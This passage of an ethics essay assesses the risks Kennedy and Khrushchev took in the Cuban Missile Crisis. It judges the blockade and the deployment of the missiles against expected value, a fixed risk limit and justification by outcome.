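Besides Kennedy and Khrushchev, Savitsky could have started a war, and so could the commander who shot down the U-2 or an American pilot carrying nuclear weapons over the Arctic. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, although some of these people would have acted out of panic rather than a mistaken estimate of the common good. If each of four submarine captains had an independent 5 percent chance of firing, the chance that at least one would fire would be about 19 percent. If each also needed the agreement of a second officer, who had an independent 5 percent chance of giving it, that chance would fall to about 1 percent.

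Kennedy had better authority to decide than the lone shooter with the revolver. He was an elected president responding to a threat that another government had created. The Organization of American States, which represents countries in the Americas, unanimously supported the blockade. But a nuclear war would also have killed people in Europe, Asia and Africa whose governments had no say, as well as Soviet citizens who could not vote out their leaders. Bernstein found no record of any top American official asking what they owed to humanity as a whole.

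Kennedy also faced some moral hazard. He agreed with his brother Robert that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, so he stood to gain personally from a policy that endangered everyone. That was a good reason to give extra attention to advisers who recommended a quieter approach, but it doesn't show that he acted for his own benefit. Welch and Blight note that the transcript of 27 October doesn't mention the congressional elections, which were little more than a week away, and that Kennedy seemed willing to accept the political damage from a trade.

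### The verdict under each standard

On expected value, the blockade was better than an attack and probably worse than a private approach followed by a blockade if necessary. Whether it was better than accepting the missiles depends on how much more dangerous they would have made the world.

Kent's fixed limit rules out the blockade if the risk was anywhere close to the participants' estimates. Even if a nuclear war had only a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, Bundy's estimate would imply a one in 10,000 risk of extinction, a hundred billion times Kent's limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. But the other options, including accepting the missiles, would almost certainly have exceeded the limit too, so the limit could not have helped Kennedy choose among his options.

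Retrospective justification seems to favour Kennedy most, since the larger missiles left Cuba and there was no war. But if Khrushchev would have accepted the same deal privately, the blockade endangered the world needlessly. The success was also incomplete. In *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, Coleman describes the CIA director warning Kennedy in mid-November that Soviet short-range missiles were still in Cuba.

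If Savitsky had fired and a nuclear war had followed, surviving investigators would have asked why Kennedy did not try private diplomacy first, and why his advisers spent so little time on accidents. Those criticisms are fair even though no war followed. Fair investigators would also have recognised that Kennedy resisted strong pressure to do something more dangerous.

Much of the disagreement about Kennedy is therefore over factual questions, such as whether Khrushchev would have accepted a private offer, how close B-59 came to firing, and what would have happened if the missiles had stayed. More Soviet records could help answer the first two, though probably not the third.

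Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two people could agree that the blockade carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war and slightly reduced the risk of a later one. One might approve because it lowered the total danger, while the other might deny that any president had the right to impose this risk on countries that had not agreed to it. They might also disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a critical chapter on Kennedy, calls the decision to go to the brink unnecessary and irresponsible. Whether it was unnecessary is mostly a question of fact, but judging it irresponsible also depends on what risks a leader may take with other people's lives.

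### Khrushchev's decision

Morgan considers Khrushchev's two strongest reasons for sending the missiles to be defending Cuba from an American invasion and narrowing the Soviet Union's large disadvantage in long-range missiles. The fear of invasion was reasonable, because the United States had backed a failed landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the CIA was running a secret sabotage campaign on the island. Khrushchev also thought that if he had to live with American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy would have to live with Soviet ones in Cuba.

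But Khrushchev's plan depended on keeping a large military operation secret until the missiles were ready. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Cuban delegation that there would be no big American reaction, and that the Soviet Union would send its Baltic Fleet if there was a problem. Khrushchev pushed the plan through despite doubts among his colleagues. He also sent tactical nuclear weapons and nuclear torpedoes, which increased the number of people who might start a nuclear war by mistake.

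The alternatives also make Khrushchev's decision harder to defend than Kennedy's. Losing Cuba would have been a serious defeat for the Soviet Union and a disaster for Castro's government, but it would not have threatened humanity's survival. Khrushchev created the confrontation, while Kennedy was responding to missiles already in Cuba. Both men exposed the rest of the world to the danger without asking, Khrushchev first and Kennedy later. On the evidence Khrushchev had, sending the missiles in secret was reckless. His decision to withdraw them was much better and should be judged separately.

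If results alone could justify a gamble, however, Khrushchev would have a good defence for putting missiles in Cuba. The United States promised not to invade Cuba, Castro stayed in power, and the American missiles left Turkey. Anyone who thinks the peaceful ending vindicates Kennedy's blockade has to explain why it does not also vindicate Khrushchev's decision, which made the blockade seem necessary.
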